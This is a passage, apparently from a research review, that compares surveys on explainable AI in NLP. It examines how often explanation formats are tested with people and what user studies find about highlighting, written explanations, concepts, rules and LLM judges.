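| How a paper counts | Split among its formats | One paradigm per paper | Yes or no for each topic |
| Feature attribution | 44.0% | 37.2%, including LIME and SHAP | 8.9% |
| Free text or language explanations | 7.1% | 14.8% | Not asked |
| Concepts | 9.7% | About 2% | 25.0% |
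| Probing | 7.8% | 11.2% | Not asked |
| Mechanistic interpretability | No category | 11.2% | 26.8% |
| Rules, tuples and graphs | 19.8% | No category | Not asked |

The decline of feature attribution is probably real. Calderon and Reichart found it using the same definitions throughout, and their figure of about 45% for 2017 is close to Shen and Huang's 44%. The 8.9% at ACL is weaker evidence of a further fall, because it seems to be based on very few papers and counts only those primarily about feature attribution.

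Language explanations also grew when measured within a single classification scheme. But Calderon and Reichart's category of language explanations is broader than Shen and Huang's free-text category, because it includes spans selected from the input. Comparing Shen and Huang's 7.1% with Calderon and Reichart's 25% for 2024 would therefore overstate the growth.

The surveys' figures for concept-based explanations differ mainly because the surveys define the category differently. Calderon and Reichart's 2% covers methods that link concepts to the model's output. They place sparse autoencoders under mechanistic interpretability, whereas Moshkovitz and colleagues count them as concept-based. Shen and Huang also included generated dictionary definitions. Because of these differences, reading the three figures as a trend would wrongly suggest that concept research collapsed and then grew more than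 tenfold.

Rules, tuples and graphs also persisted. Calderon and Reichart instructed their LLM to put knowledge graphs and neural module networks under self-explaining models, a category with 6.6% of the NLP papers. That share depends on how the category is defined. Moshkovitz and colleagues, also using an LLM, classified 29.9% of the ACL papers as primarily about models that are interpretable by construction.

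Counterfactuals matter most to Shen and Huang's argument that "why not" questions go unanswered. They found only three counterfactual papers out of 218 (1.4%). Calderon and Reichart found 3.1% for NLP over the whole decade and 4.3% among recent papers that use LLMs. Some of this increase may come from their broader definition, which includes estimating the effect of a concept, but they also count adversarial attacks as a separate category (another 5.1%). Even if the increase is entirely real, counterfactuals remain a small part of the research.

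Shen and Huang have released their annotations, and so have Calderon and Reichart. Running Calderon and Reichart's prompt on the 218 papers could settle many of these questions, because it would show how much the shares change when only the definitions change.

The methods researchers publish can also differ from those people use. Of Moshkovitz and colleagues' 34 respondents, 70.6% had used feature attribution in a recent project, more than twice the share for any other type of method. Together they named 16 attribution techniques.

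## How often explanation methods are tested with people

An explanation method can be popular even if nobody has tested whether its explanations help the people who read them. Survey estimates of the share of papers that include such a test range from 0.7% to 22%, largely because the surveys counted different things.

### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted evaluations into three levels. The table shows how these levels apply to the film classifier.

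| Level | Who takes part | Example | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | People doing a real task, often experts | The cinema manager counts favourable reviews with and without explanations | The explanations help with this task |
| Human-grounded | Usually lay people doing a simplified task | Volunteers read an explanation and guess the model's label | People can understand this kind of explanation |
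| Functionally grounded | Nobody | Software deletes the highlighted words and measures the change in the output | The explanation has a measurable property, such as faithfulness or brevity |

Application-grounded tests give the strongest evidence that explanations are useful. A test of a diagnostic aid, for example, would have doctors use it to diagnose patients. Doctors' time is expensive, so researchers may give them only part of the task. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want to know how well people do with human-written explanations, as a baseline.

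Human-grounded tests are cheaper and easier to control. They suit general questions, such as which explanations people understand best when they have little time. Participants might predict the model's output from an explanation, or say how to change the input to get a different output. They might also pick the better of two explanations, but that only measures plausibility.

An explanation method that helps people with a simplified task may not help them with the real one. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which explanations had different effects on how well people could predict a model's behaviour and on the decisions they made with its help.

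Functionally grounded tests make most sense when earlier studies with people have already shown that a kind of explanation works. For example, if experiments had found that people understand short rules better than long ones, a researcher could reasonably report only that a new method produces shorter rules. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept such tests when a method is immature or a study with people would be unethical. Mayne and colleagues' test of self-explanations is also functionally grounded, because it used LLMs instead of human readers.

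Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the evaluation should match the claim. A researcher who claims that explanations help doctors should test them with doctors, or at least with people doing a closely related task.

### What the surveys counted

Danilevsky and colleagues, whose classification of 50 NLP papers from 2013 to 2019 appeared in the previous section, also recorded how each paper evaluated its explanations. Thirty-two papers had no evaluation or only an informal one, which typically meant discussing whether a few examples matched human intuition. Twelve compared their explanations with reference explanations, and nine had people evaluate theirs. The numbers add up to more than 50 because some papers did both.

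The human evaluations involved between 1 and 25 people. Participants either rated the explanations from one method or compared several methods. Comparing explanations with reference explanations may also draw on human judgement, but it doesn't show whether a reader would benefit.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, by Nauta and colleagues, covers explainable AI in general, including work on images. Of the 312 papers that introduced a new method at twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few convincing examples. Another 58% included a quantitative evaluation, and 22% had a user study, sometimes alongside other tests. Only 23% of the user studies, or roughly 16 papers (about 5% of the total), involved domain experts working in a real application.

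Over those years, the share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell and the share with quantitative tests rose slightly, but the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. The improvement therefore came mainly from automated tests. Many of these measured how well explanations agreed with human expectations, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

The lowest figure comes from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025). With a librarian's help, the team searched Scopus, a large research database, and found 18,254 papers from the past decade with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. A narrower search for terms that suggest human testing left 253. Three people scored each of these, and the team excluded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237 papers, 128 had tested their explanations with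 people, about 0.7% of the original 18,254.

| Survey | Papers counted | Papers with human testing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danilevsky and colleagues | 50 on explaining NLP predictions | 9 | 18% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method | About 69 | 22% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 that mention explainable AI or similar terms | 128 | 0.7% |

### Why 0.7% is probably too low

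The narrower search found a paper only if its title or abstract had a word such as "human" or "user" directly followed by one such as "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The list did not include "user study", so a paper whose abstract reported "a user study with 200 physicians" would count as having no human test unless its title or abstract also used a listed phrase. A paper that described its experiment only in the main text would also count as having no human test.

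Suh and colleagues did not read the other 18,001 papers, so the 0.7% is accurate only if none of them tested anything with people. If 5% of them did, the overall share would be 5.6%. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that such searches are imprecise, but point out that even if they had missed nine out of ten human studies, the share would still be only about 7%.

Reviews that looked specifically for user studies have found many more. For *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) read the titles and abstracts of 8,226 papers from five databases and kept 1,346 that seemed to evaluate explanations with users. Of the 274 healthcare papers among these, 84 turned out to have no user study, and 82 met all of the review's strict criteria. Those 82 papers are almost two thirds of the number that Suh and colleagues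 found across all fields, even though the healthcare review excluded preprints.

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviewed another 100 articles on user studies. Some of these may also be among the healthcare papers, and not all concern modern AI.

Suh and colleagues also left out workshop papers, including any with human studies, so 128 is an undercount. The percentage isn't necessarily too low, though, because workshop papers without human studies are also missing from the total.

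Much of the remaining gap probably comes from which papers were counted. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced an explanation method, and readers could reasonably expect those papers to test it. A search for "explainable AI" can also find theoretical papers, or papers that apply an existing method to new data. For new methods, about one in five is the better estimate, because Nauta's and Danilevsky's teams both read the papers they counted. Both surveys end before LLM chatbots came into wide use, so the current rate for LLM explanations could be quite different.

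Suh and colleagues give a more reliable figure. Of the 237 papers they scored, only 54% had tested their explanations with people, although all 237 used phrases that suggest such testing. The other 46% were not necessarily misleading, since "human feedback" can refer to the data used to train a model. Some of these papers compared their results with human annotations, and others said that their method was explainable by design and needed no test.

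### Small studies and easy questions

A paper counts as tested in these surveys even if the test was poor. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report how many people took part, and several had only two or three experts. Many studies recruited students, even for systems meant for pilots or doctors. Some only asked participants whether they found the output explainable, and others compared a new method with an obviously bad alternative, such as an explanation with grammatical errors, so a method could pass either test without helping anyone.

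Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded 18 healthcare papers because their participants lacked relevant knowledge. A lay person's opinion of an explanation for a breast cancer prediction is weak evidence of whether the explanation would help a doctor.

Small studies are still common. For a 2026 paper on explaining automated fact-checks, Sun recruited 12 people online to rank 120 explanations of 40 claims by helpfulness, coverage of the evidence, repetition, consistency and overall quality. These rankings are more informative than answers to a single yes-or-no question, but they measure which explanations people believe would help them check a claim, not whether they would check it more accurately.

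Studies with real tasks are rarer still. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues list only eight earlier ones in NLP, published between 2019 and 2024. One obstacle is a lack of suitable data. They examined 53 English text datasets made for research on explanations, and asked three questions about each:

- Would anybody want the model's output and act on it?
- Could the inputs occur in practice?
- Is the task hard enough that people might rely on the model?

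Only 17 datasets met all three criteria. One popular dataset that failed asks what a waiter will do at the end of a meal, which people don't need a model to answer. Another has the model check a claim using a professional fact-checker's report on the same claim, but no such report would exist for a new claim. A third contains laptop reviews that average 15 words, so people can judge them confidently without help. The review "Handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" would be unsuitable for the same reason. Most readers can see that it is negative, so an experiment with it could not show whether explanations stop people from relying on a wrong prediction.

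Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues prioritised tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. After removing datasets with quality problems, they recommended four, which cover medical evidence, scientific claims, contracts and Indian court cases. They also said the model should be good enough to be worth consulting, but not so good that it needs no supervision. The model they trained for the medical task was too weak. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so that task may now be suitable, and others may no longer need a person.

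### Are popular formats tested more often?

None of these surveys reports how often researchers test each explanation format with people. Danilevsky and colleagues give separate totals for techniques and for evaluations. Nauta and colleagues recorded both the type of explanation and the type of evaluation for each paper, so readers could calculate the answer from their annotations, but their published totals don't combine the two. Suh and colleagues did not sort their papers by format.

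The overall rates of format use and user studies don't show how often each explanation format is tested with people. If 44 of 100 papers use feature attribution and 22 of the 100 include a user study, the share of attribution papers with a user study could be anywhere from zero, if none of the 22 use attribution, to 50%, if all of them do.

A popular format could also have the most user studies and still have a low rate. If researchers tested 10 of 96 papers on highlighting and 8 of 16 on free text, highlighting would have more studies behind it, but a new paper on free text would be much more likely to include one. (These numbers are invented.)

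Nauta and colleagues show that automated tests depend on the explanation's format. Researchers mostly use deletion tests for importance scores and heatmaps, but often score free-text explanations by how many words they share with a reference text. Heatmaps are the only format for which any paper measured whether the explanation changes when it is supposed to account for a different output. High scores for highlighting and for free text may therefore measure entirely different things.

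Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed comparing methods in a table with a row for each real task and a column for each method. Each cell would record how well people performed that task using that method. Patterns in the table could then suggest which methods to try on a new task. They warned that this would be expensive because every cell needs its own experiment. Ten methods and twenty tasks would require 200 experiments.

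### What practitioners report

Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people with at least two years' experience in explainable NLP. Ten worked in industry and five at universities. Eight had used SHAP, seven LIME, and six a gradient-based method such as integrated gradients. Their projects included detecting hate speech, matching CVs to jobs and processing insurance claims.

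Eleven of the 15 practitioners (73%) said these methods were insufficient for their goals. With so few people, the share among all practitioners could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 92%, even if the sample had been random. It was not, since Dhaini and colleagues approached 94 people through existing contacts, referrals and online searches, and most did not take part.

Thirteen of the 15 wanted explanations at least partly to justify a model's output, for example to win the trust of clients or comply with regulations. Several wanted to find faults in the model. They emphasized that a useful explanation should reflect what the model does and be easy to understand.

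The interviewees from industry said that an explanation that was clear to them could be unclear to a client or project partner. An engineer explaining a model for medical texts might also not know enough medicine to make sense of the result. They added that SHAP and LIME could be too slow for systems that have to respond immediately and impractical for LLMs, and that some of the software was poorly maintained.

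They also found it hard to judge whether an explanation was good, because there were no agreed measures and human-written reference explanations were expensive or unavailable. Their suggestions included standard benchmarks and explanations tailored to each group of users. Benchmarks would make methods easier to compare, but if they were automated, someone would still have to show the explanations to clients to find out whether they misunderstand them.

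### When a user study is unnecessary

In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) argue that not every paper on explainable AI needs a study with people. They distinguish between what counts as an explanation and which explanations are good for a particular person, and only the second question requires studying people. For example, whether volunteers liked Shapley values would not affect the validity of Lundberg and Lee's proof that these are the only scores to meet certain conditions. Freiesleben and König add that the number of possible explanations is unlimited, so researchers need some theory to decide which ones are worth testing.

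Some purposes don't depend on a reader's understanding. If a method estimates a quantity, such as the average effect of gender on a model's judgement of CVs, researchers can compare its accuracy and speed with those of other methods. But Freiesleben and König are equally critical of methods that serve no clear purpose. They advise researchers to abandon a method if they can't think of any situation in which its explanations would help someone.

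User studies can also give misleading results. Nauta and colleagues review the argument that such studies favour simple explanations that match people's expectations over ones that reflect the model more accurately. Participants might also blame the explanation for the model's mistake. These problems are a good reason not to rely on ratings, but they matter less when participants have to predict what the model will do, because a faithful explanation should then help them even if it looks odd.

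There are also practical objections to testing explanations with people. Small changes to a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, too many to test this way. Testing an early prototype may also lead researchers to drop a good idea too soon. One alternative is to simulate the users, as Ribeiro and colleagues did when they introduced LIME. They marked some words as untrustworthy and assumed that users would not want the model to rely on them. They then checked whether the explanations would alert such a user to predictions that depended on those words. The result is reliable only to the extent that real users would behave as assumed.

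Suh and colleagues compare releasing an untested explanation method to selling a drug without clinical trials. They make an exception for research that uses explanations to make scientific discoveries, because experts can check the discoveries directly. They believe such work is a small minority of the field.

The comparison with drugs applies only to methods that researchers promote as helpful to users. In a probing study, researchers may claim only that a model's internal states contain information about parts of speech. Control experiments can test this claim, and the cinema manager's opinion would not help. If the researchers also claimed that probing helps developers repair models, they would need evidence from developers. For instance, they could give two groups the same faulty classifier, let one group use the probe, and compare how many faults each group fixes.

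## What user studies find about each format

Whether a user study finds that an explanation format works depends heavily on what the study measures. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies of explanations and sorted the outcomes into four groups: understanding, trust, usability, and how well people perform with the help of an AI system.

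### What the experiments measure

The most direct test of whether people understand a model is to have them predict what it will do. Researchers call a model simulatable if people can do this. The table illustrates the common tasks using the film classifier.

| Task | What the participant does |
|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Guesses the label the model will give a new review |
| Relative simulation | Picks the review that the model will consider most positive |
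| Manipulation | Edits a review so that the model changes its label |
| Feature importance query | Says which words the model used |
| Marginal effects query | Says whether adding "handsome" would make "positive" more likely |
| Failure prediction | Guesses the model's label for reviews that it gets wrong |

Forward simulation, in which participants predict a model's output, can make people seem to understand the model better than they do. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly. A participant who ignores the explanations and judges every review correctly will predict the model's label 90% of the time. The same participant will mispredict all ten reviews that the model gets wrong, which failure prediction reveals.

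Researchers measure trust either by asking people how much they trust the model or by recording how often they follow its suggestions. Rong and colleagues recommend doing both, because the two often correlate only weakly. In one study they review, people said they trusted a model but did not really follow its suggestions.

Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's correct outputs and rejecting its wrong ones, so following the model more often is not necessarily good. In an invented example, a cinema manager checks 100 reviews, of which a classifier has labelled 80 correctly. Appropriate reliance would mean accepting those 80 labels and rejecting the other 20.

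| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels the manager accepts | 72 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Wrong labels the manager accepts | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| All labels the manager accepts | 86 | 97 |
| Reviews with the right final label | 78 | 81 |

The explanations raise both trust and accuracy, but the manager now catches only two of the model's 20 mistakes, down from six. Accuracy rises only because the model is usually right, so the same explanations could do harm with a less accurate model.

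Most of the other measures, including satisfaction, helpfulness and mental effort, come from questionnaires. In many studies, participants also report whether they understand the model, but this does not test their understanding.

### Conflicting results

Rong and colleagues tabulate the studies that compared explanations with no explanation. The totals below are counts of the papers in their table. A paper appears in both columns if, for example, one format helped and another did not.

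| Outcome | Papers with a positive effect | Papers with no clear benefit, mixed results or harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tested understanding | 8 | 7 |
| Self-rated understanding | 8 | 3 |
| Trust | 9 | 9 |
| Usability | 13 | 9 |
| Performance with AI help | 9 | 3 |

These totals are only a rough guide, because they give a small experiment the same weight as one with more than a thousand participants, and the review's text mentions a few further null results. Still, they suggest that explanations more reliably make people feel they understand a model than help them predict it.

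Some of people's sense that they understand a model is overconfidence. Rong and colleagues describe a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people rated their own understanding lower once they had to apply it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people could predict a transparent model more easily, but those who could see how it worked were worse at noticing its mistakes.

Text tasks produced some of the better results for performance. In experiments on spotting deceptive reviews, highlighted words improved people's accuracy, while example explanations did not. In a question-answering study by Feng and Boyd-Graber, novices benefited from highlighting and experts from examples. But in another text classification task, highlighting the important words reduced trust and satisfaction. Averaging results across highlighting studies would hide both the gains in performance and the losses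 in trust and satisfaction.

The choice of comparison group also affects what a user study can show. In one study in the review, people did better when they saw the model's predictions, but adding explanations led to no significant further improvement. Without a group that saw only the predictions, the improvement might have been attributed to the explanations.

### Three formats on the same text task

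In 2019, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni evaluated explanations of text classifiers for three purposes, using a different human task for each. To test whether explanations reveal a model's behaviour, they asked people to choose the better of two models. To test whether explanations justify a prediction, they asked people to guess the label from the evidence alone. To test whether explanations help people investigate uncertain predictions, they asked people to decide on the correct label with the explanation's help. The methods' strengths varied with the purpose, so a single ranking would have been misleading.

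A year later, Hase and Bansal compared LIME (highlighting), Anchors (rules) and prototypes (similar examples) on one outcome, simulatability. According to Rong and colleagues, none of the three significantly improved people's understanding of a text classifier, although LIME did help with tabular data. This is some of the most useful evidence on formats because it compares them directly. It gives no reason to prefer any of the three for text, but a non-significant result can also mean that an experiment was too small to detect a modest effect.

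The choice of task may explain some null results. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues tested explanations of BERT and of a simple linear classifier. The explanations did not significantly help people predict either model's output, a task called forward simulation. When people edited a text to change the prediction, the linear classifier's explanations helped. Popular local explanations of BERT still did not, but people did better when they saw which words mattered in general to a linear model trained to imitate BERT. The editing results would be more useful to a developer who wants to know what to change in a text, because the two tasks are similar.

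### How people misread highlighted words

Highlighting can fail even if every score is right, because people may misread the colours. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 50 crowdworkers. Each worker saw 150 sentences from online reviews, with words coloured by their supposed importance to a model. The worker rated one word in each sentence from 1 to 7 for how important it had been to the model, giving 7,500 ratings in total.

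Schuff and colleagues used random colours, which let them separate how people read highlighting from how any particular model or method behaves. If people simply read the colours, only colour strength should affect their ratings.

Workers also gave lower ratings to short words and higher ratings to words with strong positive or negative sentiment. Capital letters, a word's position, sentence length and how far the worker had got through the experiment affected the ratings too. Word length also had a significant effect in a German fact-checking task and in a repeat of the English experiment with real scores from integrated gradients.

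If "but" and "unfulfilling" have the same colour in "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", readers may still think that "unfulfilling" mattered more, because its twelve letters take up a larger coloured area. They may also expect a negative word to influence the model, as it would influence them. A developer might then overlook the model's response to "but".

Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies. Bar charts removed the effect of word length, and adjusting the colours to compensate for predicted misreadings reduced the changes over the course of the experiment. The bar chart result is a good reason to distinguish method from format, since the same scores can leave people with different impressions depending on how a designer presents them. It also means an experiment with coloured words tests the colouring along with the explanation method.

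### Sentences compared with highlighting

Researchers increasingly test whether explanations written as sentences work better than other formats. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) compared them with highlighting for detecting fake product reviews. They first interviewed ten people about how they recognize a fake. The interviewees distrusted long, promotional reviews and contradictory stories, and trusted plain language and a balance of good and bad points. The researchers wrote these cues into a prompt for ChatGPT, which classified each review and explained its decision.

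In one case, the explanation was that the reviewer described the product first as a Christmas gift for a daughter and then as a birthday gift for a son. The highlighted version coloured individual words, which can't easily show a contradiction between two sentences.

In the evaluation, 166 participants recruited online each compared the two formats side by side for six reviews. They answered on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to 2 (sentences much better). The effect size, *d*, is the average answer divided by the spread of the answers, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large.

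| Quality | Average answer | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Understandability | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| Trust | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| Decision support | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 | 0.66 |

People clearly preferred the sentences, but the table's six rows contain overlapping information. Answers about satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of 0.99, and those about trust and decision support had a correlation of 0.96. Participants seem to have formed one overall opinion and repeated it, judging only mental effort fairly separately.

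The preference also doesn't show that sentences explain a classifier better, because the two formats explained different classifiers. ChatGPT's sentences described its own decision, while the highlighting came from a separate system built by earlier researchers. Naveed and colleagues also designed the sentences around cues that people already use, without trying to reflect how ChatGPT reached its decision, and the final prompt asked for a "convincing, trustworthy" explanation. High ratings for trust and persuasiveness are therefore not very surprising.

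Those cues can be wrong. One interviewee had believed that fake reviews were long and polished, but learned during the interview that some are not. An explanation built on that belief could persuade people to accept a wrong classification. The experiment could not detect this problem, because ChatGPT had classified all six reviews correctly.

A shopper can still check the contradiction about the gifts against the review, but a developer would learn little about the classifier from it. A few participants also liked highlighting because it was quick to read. Several suggested combining a short text with selective highlights.

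### Adding sentences to other formats

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested the effect of adding written explanations to visual ones. They showed 128 people seven displays, such as a highlighted text, a SHAP chart and a heatmap on a photograph. Everyone saw each display once by itself and once with an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the added text raised average agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96. Ratings of trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

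Only one display used text, a biography with highlighted words for a model that predicts the person's job. It had the smallest gain in self-rated understanding (0.19 points) and no statistically significant gain in trust. Its understanding ratings also started out the highest, so they had less room to improve. However, the differences between displays could be due to chance.

The highlighted biography did well in this experiment, but participants in the fake-review study often found highlighting arbitrary. The tasks may explain the difference. A biography tends to contain words associated with a particular occupation, while genuine and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary. Naveed and colleagues make this point and expect highlighting to suit tasks such as sentiment classification, where single words provide more of the evidence.

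The added text described the displays and also gave information they didn't contain. Truss and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol background on each model and asked it to include accuracy improvements where these were available. For the photograph of a circuit board, the text said that heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. This gives readers a reason to trust the system even if they still can't read the heatmap. The same display had the largest gain in self-rated understanding, at 0.53 points.

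The experiment also did not test whether the extra trust was deserved. Participants did not have to predict an output or reject a wrong one, and a confidently worded paragraph about a faulty model might have raised their ratings just as much.

### Heatmaps, maps and graphs of a language model

Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, compared three ways of presenting the workings of an LLM. ELIA is a web application that analyses a version of the model OLMo 2 with seven billion parameters. Its three pages use different formats:

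- A heatmap shows how much each word of the prompt influenced each word of the answer.
- A three-dimensional map places the prompt among kinds of task, such as translation or naming a capital city.
- A graph links features inside the model, layer by layer, from the prompt to the answer.

A second LLM describes each display in sentences. Eighteen computer science students used all three pages for about an hour in total and rated them on five-point scales. The median rating was 3 for the heatmap's ease of use, the lowest in the study, and 5 for the map's clarity. Overall, the students rated the map and graph pages significantly higher than the heatmap page.

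This result suggests that feature attribution can be hard to read when applied to LLMs, because scoring every pair of prompt and answer words produces a large grid of colours. The students might not have the same difficulty with a single highlighted film review.

The pages also differed in more than format. Eidt and Feldhus checked the claims in the accompanying sentences against the data, partly with the same LLM that had written them. About 89% of the claims about heatmaps passed, compared with about 97% for the map and 96% for the graph. The less accurate heatmap text may have added to the confusion. The map and graph pages were also more interactive, and the students said they preferred displays they could explore, though the detail in the main graph overwhelmed some of them.

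The students also answered three multiple-choice questions per page. Novices got 95% right, intermediate students 98% and experts 100%. Eidt and Feldhus conclude that ELIA reduced the barriers for beginners. But nobody answered the questions without ELIA's explanations, so the novices might have done just as well with the displays alone. Scores this high also can't show much about differences between people or pages.

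### When ratings miss a difference in performance

An experiment with chess puzzles shows how misleading ratings can be. It did not involve language processing, but its design would work for any format. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), online workers practised two tactics, the fork and the pin, with a computer that recommended moves, then solved test puzzles without help. One group received no explanations, another received empty ones such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third received actionable ones such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, so the experiment tested their content, not an explanation method.

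The score rewarded people for solving a puzzle quickly and in few moves:

score = 1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds)

| Explanations | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Actionable | 0.126 | 0.129 |

For example, a two-move solution scores 0.129 if it takes 30 seconds and 0.102 if it takes 48. In the test, people who had received actionable explanations did significantly better than those who had received empty ones. But the groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice or the computer, or in how well they thought the moves had been explained, so a survey alone would not have shown the benefit of actionable explanations.

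The practice scores would also have been misleading, because people given empty explanations had the highest average during practice and the lowest in the test. To evaluate explanations for a purpose like learning, researchers therefore have to test people after the explanations are removed.

The benefit of actionable explanations is uncertain, because their advantage over no explanation was not statistically significant. Shymanski and colleagues analysed test puzzles from only 70 people, after removing unfinished attempts and those with many mistakes. They suspect that the explanations annoyed people, because the screen blurred briefly whenever one appeared. With so few people, the study could also have missed a real difference in satisfaction.

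Still, empty explanations could be useful in NLP studies. An experiment on sentences could include a group that reads "The model labelled this review positive because its wording suggests a positive opinion". If people rate that sentence as highly as a specific reason, their ratings reflect a liking for sentences. Naveed and colleagues had neither such a group nor a group without explanations. Rong and colleagues warn that comparing formats only with each other will always produce a winner, even if no format is better than no explanation.

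### Language models as judges

User studies are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to ask LLMs for ratings instead. *XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, actionability and faithfulness. The explanations concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as whether a telephone customer will leave. GPT-5.4 rated them in the roles of developer, data scientist, manager and end user. This produced more than 17,000 sets of ratings, which would be impractical to collect from people.

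To check GPT-5.4's ratings, Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues had 48 people rate six explanations of one customer's case. The main comparison used the four text-only explanations, each rated on eight qualities, which gave 32 average human ratings to compare with GPT-5.4's averages. The two sets had a fairly strong correlation of 0.69. But GPT-5.4's ratings differed from the human ones by 0.87 points on average, so they can't replace individual scores.

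Even the overall correlation between human and LLM ratings is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. GPT-5.4 gave the text-only explanations it rated an average of 5.7 for clarity and only 2.9 for actionability. If people also rate explanations higher for clarity than for actionability, the correlation will be high even when people and the LLM disagree about which explanation is clearest. Someone choosing between formats needs to know whether they agree on that.

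Agreement between GPT-5.4 and the human participants varied widely by quality. Both ranked the four explanations in the same order for simplicity and for transparency. The correlation was only 0.39 for clarity and −0.89 for actionability, where GPT-5.4's order was nearly the reverse of the human one. None of these figures is reliable, because there were only four explanations. Two random orders of four items match 1 time in 24, so a perfect match among eight qualities would not be very unusual.

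When GPT-5.4 rated text-only explanations from five methods, it gave counterfactuals the highest scores for actionability, as researchers would expect. The scores may simply reflect that expectation, because the prompt named the explanation method. The same could apply to its high faithfulness ratings for SHAP. GPT-5.4 had the explanation and a description of the model, but it could not run the model to check whether the explanation was faithful. Its faithfulness ratings barely correlated with a deletion test, but did correlate with how stable the explanations were when the input changed slightly.

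GPT-5.4 rated explanations in four roles and gave lower ratings as an end user than as a developer, which is plausible. However, Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues averaged its ratings over the roles before comparing them with human ratings, so it is still unknown whether, for example, its ratings as a manager match those of real managers. The researchers recommend using LLM ratings to screen large numbers of explanations, then running human studies on selected cases. That seems reasonable for tabular data, but text calls for more caution because LLM ratings did not correlate significantly with human ratings in Wang and colleagues' study of compressed models.

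LLMs can also stand in for human participants in experiments, as in Mayne and colleagues' test, where they predicted another model's decisions. Researchers can check each prediction against what the model did, but this doesn't make the LLM a typical reader. It may be able to use a long technical explanation that a non-specialist couldn't follow, or it may not be affected by word length as people are when they read a heatmap.

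### Rules, concepts, tuples and graphs

User studies have focused heavily on feature attribution. Rong and colleagues' table of explanation types lists about 35 papers under feature-based explanations, eight under concepts, seven under examples and four under counterfactuals. It groups rules with formats such as game strategies in a miscellaneous category and has no separate category for tuples or graphs. These papers cover images, sound and tabular data as well as text, so there is even less evidence for NLP.

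Rules have mixed results. In a study of image classification by Buçinca and colleagues, rules improved trust, self-rated understanding and people's performance. Another study found that rules had no significant effect on trust. On text, the clearest evidence in the review is Hase and Bansal's null result for Anchors. Those rules explain individual predictions, so the result is weak evidence about whether a short set of rules for a whole classifier would help users anticipate its mistakes. Cesarini and colleagues compared output formats for text classification in 2024, and their participants found global explanations more satisfying and trustworthy than local ones, but less practical.

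Many studies of concept explanations test whether people can recognize the concept. If people can't tell that a group of texts represents "visual beauty", an explanation that uses the concept is useless. But people who recognize a concept may still not understand the model. When Sixt and colleagues tested understanding with an image model, neither concepts nor counterfactuals did better than showing example images for each class. An audio study also found no significant benefit from concepts. Text might be different, because a concept such as "plot" has a familiar name, whereas a visual concept may be hard to describe. Researchers could easily test a concept bottleneck by having people correct one rating and predict whether the label will change.

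The ELIA study comes closest to testing tuples and graphs with users, but its graph shows features inside a model, and its students mainly rated how usable the page was. A chain of facts such as Dallas → Texas → Austin is meant instead to let a reader check an answer link by link. A suitable experiment would include chains with a false link and test whether people who see the chain catch the error more often than people who see only the answer or the highlighted source text. It should also include correct chains that the model did not use, to see whether people mistake them for the model's reasoning.
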